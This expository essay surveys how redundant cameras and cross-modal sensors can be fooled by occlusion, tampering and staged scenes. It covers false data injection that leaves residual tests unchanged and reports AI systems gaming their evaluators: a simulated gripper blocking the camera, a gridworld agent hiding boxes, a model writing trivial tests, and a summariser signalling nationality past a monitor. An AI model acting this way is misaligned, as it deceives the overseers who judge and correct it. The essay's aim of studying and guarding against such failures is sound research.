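# Multiple Viewpoints and Cross-Modal Checks Against Occlusion and Staged Scenes

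## What agreement between several observers shows

When people cannot inspect something themselves, they often rely on several cameras, instruments or reports and check whether the results agree, since any one of them can be misleading. For example, an engineer training a robot arm to pick up a cup may judge each attempt using three cameras, one above the table and one on either side. If the gripper appears to hold the cup in all three views, the engineer records a success. That is often a sensible conclusion, but the views can also agree when the gripper holds nothing. How strongly their agreement supports the conclusion depends on what makes a view misleading and on whether anything has been searching for views that mislead in that way.

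Each camera is a *channel*, a route by which an observer learns about a scene. A laser rangefinder, a witness, a written record and a report from whoever did the work are also channels. Comparing the three pictures is a *consistency check*, a test of whether the evidence from several channels could all fit the same scene. The check is *cross-modal* if the channels rest on different kinds of physical or documentary evidence, such as images and laser range measurements, or an inspector's factory visits and a country's import records.

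A *false positive* is a failure that the observer scores as a success. The simplest cause is *occlusion*, in which something blocks the observer's view of what matters, here the contact between fingers and cup. *Tampering* means altering a sensor, its signal or its record without changing the scene, as when someone plays yesterday's video in place of the live feed. *Staging* means arranging the real scene so that working, unaltered cameras give a false impression, for example by putting a light plastic dummy in the gripper and hiding the real cup behind a box. Occlusion can happen by accident or be part of staging, as it was when a simulated gripper moved between a camera and the object it should have grasped.

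Many false positives happen by accident. Others come from an *optimizer*, which is any process or agent that searches for whatever scores well with the observer. Examples include a military deception planner, a designer who revises a pattern until a detector misses it, and a training algorithm, which keeps whatever scores well without intending to deceive anyone. In robot training, the observer may itself be software called a *reward model*, a learned program that scores behaviour, here usually from video. Its scores then train the policy, the program that chooses the robot's movements.

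Channels are *independent* if their errors do not share a cause, so that one misleading picture does not make a second more likely. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, says that the verdicts of jurors or repeated medical tests must be independent of each other given the true state of the world. Good cameras usually agree because they film the same cup, and they can still be independent in this sense. They fail the condition if, given what is actually there, an error by one makes an error by another more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions*, distinguish four notions of independence between people's opinions, and which one applies depends on the circumstances, including any evidence that everyone sees.

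### Three ways to agree on a falsehood

Channels can agree on something false because they share a blind spot. If all three cameras hang from the ceiling, none of them shows whether fingers have closed under an object's rim or are only hovering above it. This can happen without anyone planning it, and a fourth camera at table height would fix it.

Several observers can also agree because someone has tampered with all of them. This is harder than it may seem, because the forged pictures must match each other in timing, light and the positions of objects, and a picture from a single camera out of the forger's reach can conflict with the rest. R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, made it a rule that using several channels at once makes a counterfeit easier to detect. However, adding more *controlled channels*, whose content the deceiver decides,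 does not help the observer.

In a staged scene every channel is accurate. If the stager puts a plastic dummy of a china cup in the closed gripper, the cameras correctly show a cup-shaped object there. Better lenses would sharpen the picture of the dummy, and a fourth and fifth camera would not expose it if it looks right from all sides. The engineer needs a channel that responds to some property the dummy lacks. A scale under the arm might work if the plastic is lighter than the china.

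### What three passes are worth

Some arithmetic shows how much the number of cameras matters and how much its effect depends on other things. In this example, an arm succeeds in one attempt out of ten. A true success always looks like one on every camera, and a failure looks like a success on any given camera with probability 0.2. An attempt "passes" on a camera when it looks like a success there.

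Of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed and 900 fail. One camera passes all the successes and 180 of the failures, so only 100 of its 280 passes, or about 36%, are correct. Although the camera correctly shows every success and four in five failures, a pass is more likely to be wrong than right because failures are so common.

With three independent cameras, a failure goes undetected only if all three views mislead the engineer, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. About 7 of the 900 failures therefore pass all three checks. A joint pass is correct in 100 of 107 cases, or about 93%, which is a strong argument for redundancy.

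The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write r for the share of attempts that truly succeed, q for the chance that one camera passes a failure, and n for the number of independent cameras. Then the chance that a joint pass is right equals

r / (r + (1 − r)qⁿ).

List derives a similar formula for juries, and his main correction to Condorcet's version is to include r, the probability that the hypothesis was true before anyone looked. His formula is shorter because it assumes that jurors err equally often in both directions, whereas the cameras here err in only one. Equivalently, each independent pass multiplies the odds of a real success by 1/q, which is five here.

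Now suppose half of each camera's errors come from a shared cause that affects all three at once, such as glare from one window. The glare produces three false passes together in 90 of the 900 failures, and coincidence adds about one more. A joint pass is then right in 100 cases out of 191, or about 52%. An engineer who tested the cameras one at a time would notice no difference, because each still passes 180 failures. Adding more cameras exposed to the same glare barely helps, since they can remove only the one coincidence, which brings the figure to 100 out of 190 at best.

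The theory of juries has a similar ceiling. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors vote independently and each is more often right than wrong, the chance of a correct majority rises towards certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors observe a shared body of evidence rather than the crime itself, so their votes depend on the crime only through that evidence. In this model, the chance of a correct verdict rises only as far as the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the standard of proof is higher than that, no number of jurors can establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A staged scene fits the model closely, with the cameras as the jurors and the scene as shared evidence that someone controls.

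Sensors can agree on a wrong reading because of a shared accidental cause, without anyone trying to deceive them. On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 left Bilbao with 109 people on board. It had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing; if it grows too large, the wing stalls. *Interim Report* (2015), by the German accident investigators, BFU, records that two of the sensors' vanes froze during the climb, about a minute apart, at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The flight computers compare each sensor with the mean of all three and reject one that differs too much. Unless they have rejected one of the first two sensors, they use only those two to control the aircraft, and those were the two that had frozen. The stall protection activates at a lower angle as the aircraft speeds up. That threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading, when the co-pilot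 disengaged the autopilot. The protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the autopilot was disengaged, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working, because it disagreed with the other two.

The crew stopped the descent by pulling back on the sidestick, and had to keep pulling for most of an hour. Technicians on the ground, who had seen the three values in an automatic message, then suggested that the two sensors in agreement might be the frozen ones. The crew restored normal handling by switching off the unit that processed data from one of those two. An examination of the sensors at the manufacturer found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

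In the other accident the investigators did find the shared cause. An A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the French investigation, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without masking the sensors properly, and water got into at least two of the three. The water froze at altitude and held two vanes at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, both plausible values for cruising flight. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low height to check the stall protection, which failed because it relied on the blocked sensors. The third sensor did set off a stall warning, but the crew lost control. The investigators also cited the pilots' lack of training for such check flights. Three sensors guard well against one faulty part, but a single rinse can let water into all of them.

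The difficulty of the task matters as much as shared causes do. If the cameras are independent again but the arm's task is so hard that it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, a million attempts bring 100 successes, and about 8,000 of the 999,900 failures pass all three cameras. Only about 1% of joint passes are then real successes, even though the cameras are as accurate as before. More cameras would help here, since each multiplies the odds of a real success by five, and eight independent cameras would bring the figure above 97%. With the glare from the window, however, no number of cameras would raise it much above 0.1%.

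### Failures that happen and failures that a search selects

All these figures depend on 0.2 being a fixed property of a camera. This value applies to failures that occur without regard to the cameras, such as when a cup slips and the angle occasionally hides the slip.

Redundancy deals well with failures of that sort. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2023), in *To Fuse or Not to Fuse*, tested it on a flying robot that tracked its own movement with a camera system, a laser scanner and a surveying instrument on the ground. They deliberately corrupted the data with dropouts, added noise and drifting position estimates. Their program compared the velocities that each pair of sensors implied and excluded a faulty sensor because it disagreed with all the others. The errors were far smaller than those from merging all the data. When only two sensors remain and they disagree, the comparison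 does not show which is wrong. The program then had to test each against the robot's own running estimate, and it sometimes kept switching between the good sensor and the bad one. These count as chance failures here because, although the experimenters chose the corruption, nothing searched for corruption that would get past the comparison.

An optimizer can raise the rate at which failing grasps pass all the cameras. If it tries 300 different failing grasps, each with a 0.8% chance of passing three independent cameras, the chance that at least one passes is about 91%. If a flicker in the signal caused the pass, repeating the grasp gains nothing, because the optimizer can't reproduce the flicker. If the arm's pose caused it, the same pose will produce the same three misleading images again. An algorithm that keeps what scores well will keep that pose, and failures will then pass nearly every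 time. The cameras' measured error rate of 0.2 was correct for the failures the engineer tested, but the optimizer now produces different ones.

A search that keeps only the grasps that pass all three cameras also undoes the cameras' independence. The cameras share no window or cable, and their errors were unrelated on accidental failures. But the search collects exactly the cases in which their errors coincide, so it becomes the common cause of those errors.

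A search tends to settle on whichever is easier to reach, a real success or a staged one. Suppose that one try in 10,000 produces a real grasp and one in 1,000 produces a false grasp that passes every camera. Only about 9% of the attempts that pass are then real. Adding twenty cameras that the same false grasp also passes leaves that share unchanged, while adding one channel that makes the false grasp a hundred times rarer raises it to about 91%. A human planner makes the same comparison in money and days. The difficulty of staging relative to real success therefore matters as much as the number of cameras, and an observer can make staging harder or real success easier. A better gripper, which makes real grasps easier, might improve the reliability of a pass as much as another camera would.

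### The residual test

When the channels deliver numbers, engineers have a standard consistency check. Suppose three sensors measure how far along a table a cup stands, and they read 10, 10 and 13 centimetres. The position that best fits these readings, by least squares, is their average, 11. The readings differ from it by −1, −1 and 2. These differences are the *residual*, and their overall size is √(1 + 1 + 4), about 2.4. If ordinary noise in such sensors seldom produces a residual larger than, say, 1, the readings fail the check.

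Readings of 13, 13 and 13 pass the agreement test perfectly because each one equals their average. They pass equally well whether the cup is at 13, the cup is at 10 and someone has altered all three signals, or the cup is at 10 behind a screen and a dummy stands at 13.

The same holds for any number of sensors and unknown quantities. Write x for the list of unknowns, z for the list of readings, e for the noise, and H for the table of numbers that gives each reading's response to each unknown. Then

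z = Hx + e.

For the cup, x is one number and H is a column of three ones. The observer computes the best-fitting estimate x̂ and tests whether the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is below a threshold τ. The threshold depends on the expected noise and on how many false alarms the observer will tolerate. Lin and Xiong (2021), in *Mahalanobis distance-based robust approaches against false data injection attacks*, formally define readings as consistent if some x brings the residual below τ. The definition requires more readings than unknowns, because otherwise some x will fit almost any readings.

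Now change the state from x to x + c, where c is any change at all. With the same noise, the new readings are

z′ = H(x + c) + e = z + Hc.

The least-squares estimate follows the readings exactly, so it becomes x̂ + c. Subtract the one from the other:

z′ − H(x̂ + c) = z + Hc − Hx̂ − Hc = z − Hx̂.

Adding the same error c to every reading shifts the estimate by c but leaves the residuals unchanged, so the test cannot detect the error, however large c is. In the example, an error of 3 changes readings of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 to 12.9, 13.0 and 13.1, and the residuals are still −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

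The result entered security research through work on electricity grids. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, considered a control centre that estimates a grid's state from meters spread across it. Power engineers had long used the residual to find bad readings, including correlated ones, and assumed that such readings would usually increase it. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows H can add Hc to the readings and move the estimate by c without raising the residual. The attacker does not have to forge readings from meters that do not respond to the altered quantity. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker had to compromise only 10 of them in most cases to put a chosen error into one variable.

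The attack is hard to carry out. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer version under the same title, point out that H changes with every maintenance job and equipment failure, that normally only the control centres know its current form, and that many of the meters are in protected substations. Their linear equation is an approximation that loses accuracy on large grids, and an experienced operator might notice the attack. An attacker who can reach only some of the meters also needs a change c that leaves the readings of all the others unchanged, and such a change may not exist. A single meter out of the attacker's reach can be enough to expose the forgery if it responds to the quantity in question.

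Staging removes most of these demands. A tamperer has to work out Hc and write it into the meters, whereas a stager changes the scene by c and the sensors, working as designed, produce Hc. The stager doesn't need to know H or break into a substation, and even a hidden camera the stager doesn't know about will agree with the other sensors. The stager does need a physical object with the right properties, which may be cheap or very expensive.

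The two cases also differ in where the error occurs. In the tampering case, the estimate itself is false because nothing stands at 13. In the staging case, the sensors correctly locate an object at 13, but the observer then wrongly concludes that it is the cup. No residual measures that step. A cross-modal channel can partly test it, as when the scale gives a weight that no real cup would have, but only if the observer already knows roughly what the cup weighs. Otherwise the cup's weight is a new unknown, which can always be set to match the reading.

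Checking how readings change over time can also reveal tampering. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2021) studies attackers who keep even the rate of false alarms normal. Its monitor tracks how the test value jumps between moments, because forged readings may jump by the wrong amounts or change direction at the wrong rate. Bonczek and Bezzo tested the monitor in simulations of an unmanned ground vehicle and also worked out a worst case in which an attacker evades it. Lin and Xiong also check readings against a prediction from the previous state, but they assume that the attacker has left most of the sensors alone. Neither method helps much against a dummy, because readings of it carry the natural noise of working sensors. Observation over time could expose a dummy only through its behaviour, such as standing in the same spot for a week.

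How hard it is to stage a convincing scene, and whether anyone will find a way to do it, depends on what is being judged and which channels the observer adds. The algebra does not settle either question. Another camera, a different kind of sensor or an independent witness may make staging the result harder than achieving it, which gives the optimizer an incentive to achieve it. The optimizer may instead learn to satisfy the new channel along with the others. Evidence about which outcome occurs, and with which kinds of channel, comes from robot training, machine perception, AI alignment research, military deception and weapons inspection, whose researchers seldom read each other's work.

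## The simulated gripper that blocked the camera

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing a formula for success. People watched short clips of a robot's movements and picked the better one, and a program learned a reward model from their choices. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The robot learned this trick in training because the evaluators could not detect it from a single camera view, and their approval reinforced it.

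### How choices between clips became a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method. A person compares two clips of one to two seconds each and answers that the left is better, the right is better, the two are equal, or it is impossible to tell. The program discards answers of "can't tell" and fits the reward model to the rest, on the assumption that people usually choose the clip with the higher total reward. If the model gives two clips totals of R₁ and R₂, the basic formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

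exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the model means inferring the totals from people's choices. If people prefer one behaviour to another in nine comparisons out of ten, its lead must be about 2.2.

Suppose the evaluators compare a real grasp, a gripper hovering in front of the object and an obvious miss. They prefer the grasp to the miss nine times in ten, and the hover to the miss equally often, but they split evenly between the grasp and the hover because the two look alike. The fitted model then gives the grasp and the hover the same reward, 2.2 above the miss, but hovering is much easier to learn than closing fingers around an object.

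Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which is a reasonable way to model slips of attention. But a hovering gripper is likely to mislead everyone who watches the clip, so adding evaluators would not help much. They also fitted several reward models, usually three, to overlapping samples of the answers, and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Models trained on the same mistaken answers would probably agree about the hover.

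Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played the same volley endlessly. New comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts people's choices badly. With the hovering gripper, however, people misread the clips themselves, so they would have approved new clips of it too.

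Giving the reward model better data about the scene would not have helped either. In the paper's robot tasks, the model received numbers describing the robot's state, while people saw only video. OpenAI does not report what the gripper's reward model received. But even if it had the exact positions of the gripper and object, it was still being trained to match judgments people made from a single camera view.

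Under the instructions for those tasks, people had to judge only what they saw in a clip. In the pendulum-balancing task, they also had to rank an upright pendulum in view higher than one that had left the screen. A similar rule for the gripper would penalise a hidden grasp, but only if the evaluator noticed that the gripper was hiding something.

### The repair, and what a side camera would add

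The paper does not mention the gripper, and the first-hand account is a few sentences and an animation in the post. The team drew thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth, and OpenAI says this addressed the problem. The post gives no count of real and false grasps before or after the change, and it does not report whether the robot went on to grasp reliably. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, attributes the problem to the single viewpoint but adds no data about the repair. This diagnosis is plausible, but neither account describes a run with two cameras that would test it.

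A camera records an object's direction well but its distance poorly. If the camera is one metre from a ball and the gripper hovers ten centimetres in front of the ball, the gripper looks only about 11% larger than it would at the ball, which is easy to miss in a two-second clip. A camera one metre to the side of the ball would show a gap of almost six degrees, about three fingers' width at arm's length. The white lines probably helped by giving evaluators a scale for depth in the original picture. They could reveal the ten-centimetre gap, but anything the gripper covered would stay hidden.

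To appear to grasp the ball in both views, a small gripper would have to lie on both cameras' lines of sight to the ball. Those lines cross only at the ball, so the arm would have to move its gripper there, which is most of what a real grasp requires. The gripper could still surround the ball without holding it if its fingers hid the remaining gap from both cameras. A large hand might not need to reach the ball, because its fingers could block one camera's view while its wrist blocked the other's. Experiments with multi-camera reward models would be needed to show how often training produces such poses.

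### A small world in which blocking pays

The post gives too little detail to calculate what the robot gained by blocking the camera. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a much simpler problem, called Camera Dropbox, in which the calculation is possible. They based it on a toy model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015.

A robot on a four-by-four grid should push one of two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row looks along the row towards the hole, and the episode ends when a box drops into the hole in view of the camera. The robot receives an *observed reward* of 1 for every box that goes in. The designers' *intended reward* is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. Every step carries a penalty of 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

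The robot can push one box into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera, then push the other box into the hole, and finally push in the blocking box. This is occlusion in the sense used so far, because the camera works normally throughout, though Farquhar and colleagues describe it as sensor tampering.

In one layout, with columns counted from the left and rows from the bottom, the first box is in column 2, row 2, the second is in column 3, row 3, and the robot starts in column 3, row 2. The robot pushes a box by moving into its cell. It can put the first box into the hole in four moves (left, up, left, down). To block the camera first, it needs four moves to get above the second box and two to push it down into the bottom row. It then repeats the original four moves, takes four more to get around the blocking box, and pushes that box into the hole with the last two.

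| Route | Steps | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, in view | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Block the camera, then both boxes | 16 | 1.84 | −0.16 |

The twelve extra steps reduce the reward by 0.12 but earn another full point. Blocking would stop being worthwhile only if it took at least 100 more steps than the honest route, and the episode ends after 50. To deter blocking in this layout, the penalty per step would have to be more than 1/12, or about 0.083, which would also cut the reward for doing the job properly by a third.

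A hypothetical second camera above the top left cell would look down the left-hand column to the hole, and either camera could end the episode. The robot would need one box to block the bottom row and another to block the column. With only two boxes, it would have none left to push into the hole out of view. The first box to enter the hole would therefore end the episode, so the robot would gain nothing by blocking a camera.

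With three boxes, the robot again gets a higher observed reward by blocking the cameras. It can block them with two boxes, push in the third, and then push in one of the blockers, which ends the episode. If all this takes 30 steps, the observed reward is 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, far above 0.96. With N boxes and K cameras that each need a separate box to block them, the robot can collect up to N − K + 1 rewards, as long as N is at least K. Blocking increases the observed reward when N − K is greater than the penalty for the extra steps. Another camera might add ten steps, which reduce the reward by only 0.1, but blocking it also uses a box that could have earned a full point. The second camera is therefore useful mainly when there are few boxes.

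The second camera's position also matters. If it stands beside the first and looks along the same row, one box blocks both. No box on a flat grid can block a camera hanging directly over the hole.

### Removing the reward for setting up a trick

Farquhar and colleagues changed the training and left the camera and the observed reward alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the total reward expected over the rest of the episode. Pushing a box in front of the camera earns nothing itself, but a second point follows later, so ordinary training reinforces it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), credits each action only with its immediate reward and an approval score. An overseer sets this score by estimating how useful the action will be for what comes next, without seeing what it leads to. Moving a box in front of the camera then scores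 well only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer. They computed the best policy for the intended reward, used the future reward expected under that policy as the approval score, and added varying amounts of random noise to it. An agent trained one step at a time did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common as they lengthened the horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards counted. When the approval score was very noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did well without blocking the camera. In a test with neural networks, ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera, while MONA produced one that pushed in one box. MONA also removed the behavior from an agent that blocked the camera every time at the start of training.

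In one variation, much like adding a camera, Farquhar and colleagues used four semi-transparent boxes and varied whether the robot needed one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before blocking appeared. But to choose a safe horizon, designers would have to know in advance how hard the easiest trick was.

The same paper tested MONA on language models, including one that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were a channel controlled by the model under evaluation. Ordinary training led it to write the same trivial test ten times, along with code that did little more than pass it. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on separate, better ones.

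In another task, a model summarised loan applications and made decisions from its summaries, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signalling returned when the researchers based the approval score on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries, because approval again depended on outcomes.

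An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good plan if the overseer can't recognise that it is good. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. They advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that earn their reward in a single step.

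The gridworld was a favourable test because the simulated overseer started from the right policy and erred only at random, but a person watching through one camera makes the same mistake every time the same pose appears. MONA would probably not have stopped the gripper's trick, since moving in front of the ball looks like progress and the final pose looks like success once the arm reaches it. Farquhar and colleagues mention another approach to single-step tricks, in which Liang and co-workers (2025) show evaluators the simulated outcome of an action. A clip that continued until the arm rose would show the ball still on the table. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that judging by outcomes can bring back multi-step tricks.

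### Feedback from people who see only part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of what happens when evaluators see only part of a scene. Write s for everything that happens in an attempt, G(s) for its true value and O(s) for what the evaluator observes. The evaluator cannot tell exactly what happened, so they hold a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability they give to each attempt s′ after seeing that observation. Their rating is the average value over these possibilities:

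G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over s′.

Lang and colleagues assume that people choose between observations by the same kind of formula as before, with these averages in place of true values. They call this optimistic, since real people are less consistent. If each attempt always produces the same observation, the standard method learns G_obs, up to a constant, rather than G, even with unlimited comparisons. It then gives its highest rating to the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

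Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a hover 0, but both produce the same picture of a gripper covering a ball. The evaluator believes 70% of such pictures show a real grasp, so both receive 0.7. If the arm could also roll the ball to a place where it is easier to grasp, and this was worth 0.4, the evaluator would see it clearly and rate it 0.4. An arm that can't yet grasp would therefore learn to hover instead of rolling the ball, because hovering scores higher.

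Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy appears to achieve more than it does. They also define *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up some real performance to make a good impression. For example, an arm with a firm grip might waste time turning the ball towards the camera. They prove that when the policy learned in this setting is not truly the best, it shows at least one of these failures. Their own example is an AI assistant that installs software and learns to hide error messages because the user takes a clean log as a good sign.

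The evaluator's 70% may have been accurate early in training, but the correct figure is zero once the policy hovers every time. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly would not be misled and could rate it correctly without watching. Real evaluators don't have that knowledge, but an engineer could inspect a few covered attempts by hand and revise the 70% without installing another camera.

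Lang and colleagues also ask what a program could learn if it knew and accounted for the evaluator's beliefs. From the evaluator's choices between observations, it can learn only the averages. Any change to G that leaves all the averages the same also leaves all the choices the same, so the program can't detect it from any amount of feedback. They call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It disappears in some settings, but in others it is large enough that a policy consistent with all the feedback can be arbitrarily bad.

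In the gripper example, let g be the value of a grasp and h the value of a hover, and set the value of a visible miss at 0. The evaluator's choices show that 0.7g + 0.3h = 0.7. The true values, g = 1 and h = 0, fit this equation, but so do g = 0.7 and h = 0.7. The program therefore can't distinguish an evaluator who wants grasps from one who values a grasp and a hover equally.

The grasp and the hover look different from a side camera, so the choices reveal g and h separately. A second camera next to the first doesn't help, because the grasp and the hover still look alike from there. If the fingers can also surround the ball without gripping it, and this loose hold looks like a grasp to both the front and side cameras, the choices again reveal only an average, this time of the grasp and the loose hold. A third camera helps only if the two look different from its position, whereas a force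 sensor in the fingers would distinguish them directly.

A cue can also remove the ambiguity without settling any single case. Suppose the white lines produce two kinds of covered picture, and the evaluator thinks that 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second show a grasp. The evaluator's choices then give both 0.9g + 0.1h and 0.2g + 0.8h, which is enough to solve for g and h. But the program has to know those percentages, and people's beliefs are hard to measure. In small proof-of-concept experiments, Lang and colleagues found that modelling the evaluator's limited view could improve the learned policy. Their analysis assumes that observations depend only on what happens in the scene, so it leaves out AI systems that report their own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and claims they are growing.

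## Several cameras in robot reward models

In 2017, people judged the robot's clips, and a side camera might have shown them that the gripper held nothing. Robot researchers now often use a reward model instead, already trained on large collections of robot video, which scores each attempt from pictures and a written instruction. Some of these models use several cameras, and the extra views usually make the scores more accurate on recorded attempts. There is much less evidence about the effect of extra views when a policy is trained to maximize the score.

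### How a reward model scores a video

Robometer, a reward model that Anthony Liang and co-workers published in 2026, appears in several of the experiments below. It takes frames from an attempt, together with an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely the robot is to have succeeded. To estimate progress, it spreads probability over ten bins between 0 and 1 and averages the bin centres, weighted by probability. If it puts 70% on the bin centred at 0.85 and 30% on the bin centred at 0.75, the estimated progress is 0.82. RoboReward-8B, which Tony Lee and co-workers published in the same year, rates an attempt from 1 to 5.

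Some simpler rewards use a vision-language model, trained on pictures and text, to convert a camera picture and a sentence describing the desired result into two lists of numbers. The reward rises as the two lists become more alike.

All these scores depend on where the camera is. An external camera on a stand shows the whole table, but the arm often passes in front of the object during the grasp, when contact matters most. Tu, Tan and colleagues point out in *AnyviewMeter* (2026) that, from this camera's angle, a cube resting on another cube can look much like a cube standing behind it. A wrist camera stays close to the fingers, so it can often show the contact the external camera misses. But it may show a cup between the fingers without showing which plate is underneath, and its picture changes whenever the arm moves.

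The two cameras usually fail for different reasons, so one often has a clear view when the other doesn't. Their errors are not fully independent, though, because a large object in the gripper can fill the wrist camera's picture while the arm holding it blocks the external view.

### Recorded attempts

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared single-view and multi-view versions of its reward model on 180 attempts by real robots. There were 60 attempts at each of three tasks (stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk), split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. The single-view version judged 151 outcomes correctly (83.9%), and the multi-view version 167 (92.8%). The extra views therefore cut errors from 29 to 13. That reduction may include both false positives and rejected successes, since accuracy reflects both.

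Tan and colleagues plausibly attribute the gain to occlusion. When a hand covers the block during stacking, another camera can still show whether the block is in place. They also blame single cameras for the results of two earlier reward models, which judged fewer than 40% of the attempts correctly, but that can't be the whole explanation, since their own model did more than twice as well with one camera. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 also reached 83.9%. How well a model interprets a picture clearly matters a great deal, however many cameras there are.

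The accuracy of a score over time matters too, because a policy often receives rewards throughout an attempt. Tu and colleagues adapted Robometer to four simulated tasks and measured the average gap between its progress estimate and the true progress recorded by the simulator. They compared a single camera, the average of separate estimates from two cameras, and a model that processes both pictures together. These are the errors for cameras far outside the range of directions used in training:

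| Task | One camera | Average of two | Two processed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Averaging helped with pushing and insertion but slightly increased the error on the other two tasks. It can do much worse when one camera is poor. In a test of the original Robometer, the best camera's estimates had a correlation of 0.788 with progress, but averaging them with the worst camera's reduced the correlation to 0.434.

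Processing the pictures together can give a more accurate score than averaging separate scores. Suppose a peg must line up with a hole from left to right and from front to back. The front camera shows only the left-right alignment, and the side camera shows only the front-back alignment. If half the pegs that look aligned in one picture are misaligned in the other direction, each picture alone supports a score of only 0.5. When both pictures show good alignment, the average is still 0.5, although together they show that the peg is in line.

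The joint model also received the geometry of the cameras. Each patch of a picture came with the line in space along which the camera views it, described by a direction d and a moment m = c × d, where c is the camera's position. For two lines, the quantity

d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂

is zero only if they meet or run parallel. Any other value rules out the possibility that the two patches show the same point. A value of zero doesn't prove that they do, and geometry cannot recover what neither camera can see.

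Most of the improvement came from joint processing rather than from this geometry. In the cube-picking test, a simple joint model without geometry reduced the error from 0.101 to 0.049. Letting information pass in both directions between simultaneous pictures reduced it to 0.037, and adding the camera geometry reduced it to 0.034. Tu and colleagues trained each version only once, and they trained the simple joint model for half as long as the later ones, so exactly how much each change helped is uncertain.

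On a real robot, the mean error was 0.104 for a fixed camera, 0.107 for a wrist camera, 0.103 for their average and 0.081 when the model processed both views jointly. The test clips were successful demonstrations, which Tu and colleagues also played backwards, froze partway through or interrupted with a short step back. The results show that the joint model follows progress better, but because no clip showed a failed attempt, they don't test whether it would recognise a gripper that only seems to hold a cup. The team did not train a policy on the scores.

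### Averages and minimums

The simplest way to combine several cameras is to average their scores. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, did this with six views of a simulated arm picking up a cube. Scores for the same moment were quite different between cameras, and they wanted a steadier reward. If the six errors are independent and equal in size, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

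Suppose five cameras score an attempt at 0.9 and the sixth scores it at 0.1. The mean is 0.77 and the minimum is 0.1. With the success threshold of 0.6 from Robometer's published training recipe, the attempt would pass by the mean but fail by the minimum.

If only the sixth camera shows a gap between the fingers and the cup, using the mean accepts a failed grasp. If the grasp is real but the arm is blocking that camera, using the minimum rejects a successful one. The six scores are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

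The more common mistake depends on how often cameras are blocked. Suppose a real success scores 0.9 on a clear camera and 0.1 on a blocked one, and each of the six cameras is blocked in 10% of successful attempts, independently of the others. All six cameras have a clear view of the failures. The table also includes a rule that ignores the lowest score and requires the second-lowest to exceed 0.6.

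| Rule | Honest successes accepted | Failure exposed by one camera | Failure exposed by two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean above 0.6 | 98% | accepted | accepted |
| Second-lowest above 0.6 | 89% | accepted | rejected |
| Minimum above 0.6 | 53% | rejected | rejected |

The minimum rejects nearly half the honest successes here. The robot could withdraw its arm before the final picture so that it blocks fewer cameras. If that reduced blocking to 1% per camera, the minimum would accept 94% of honest successes.

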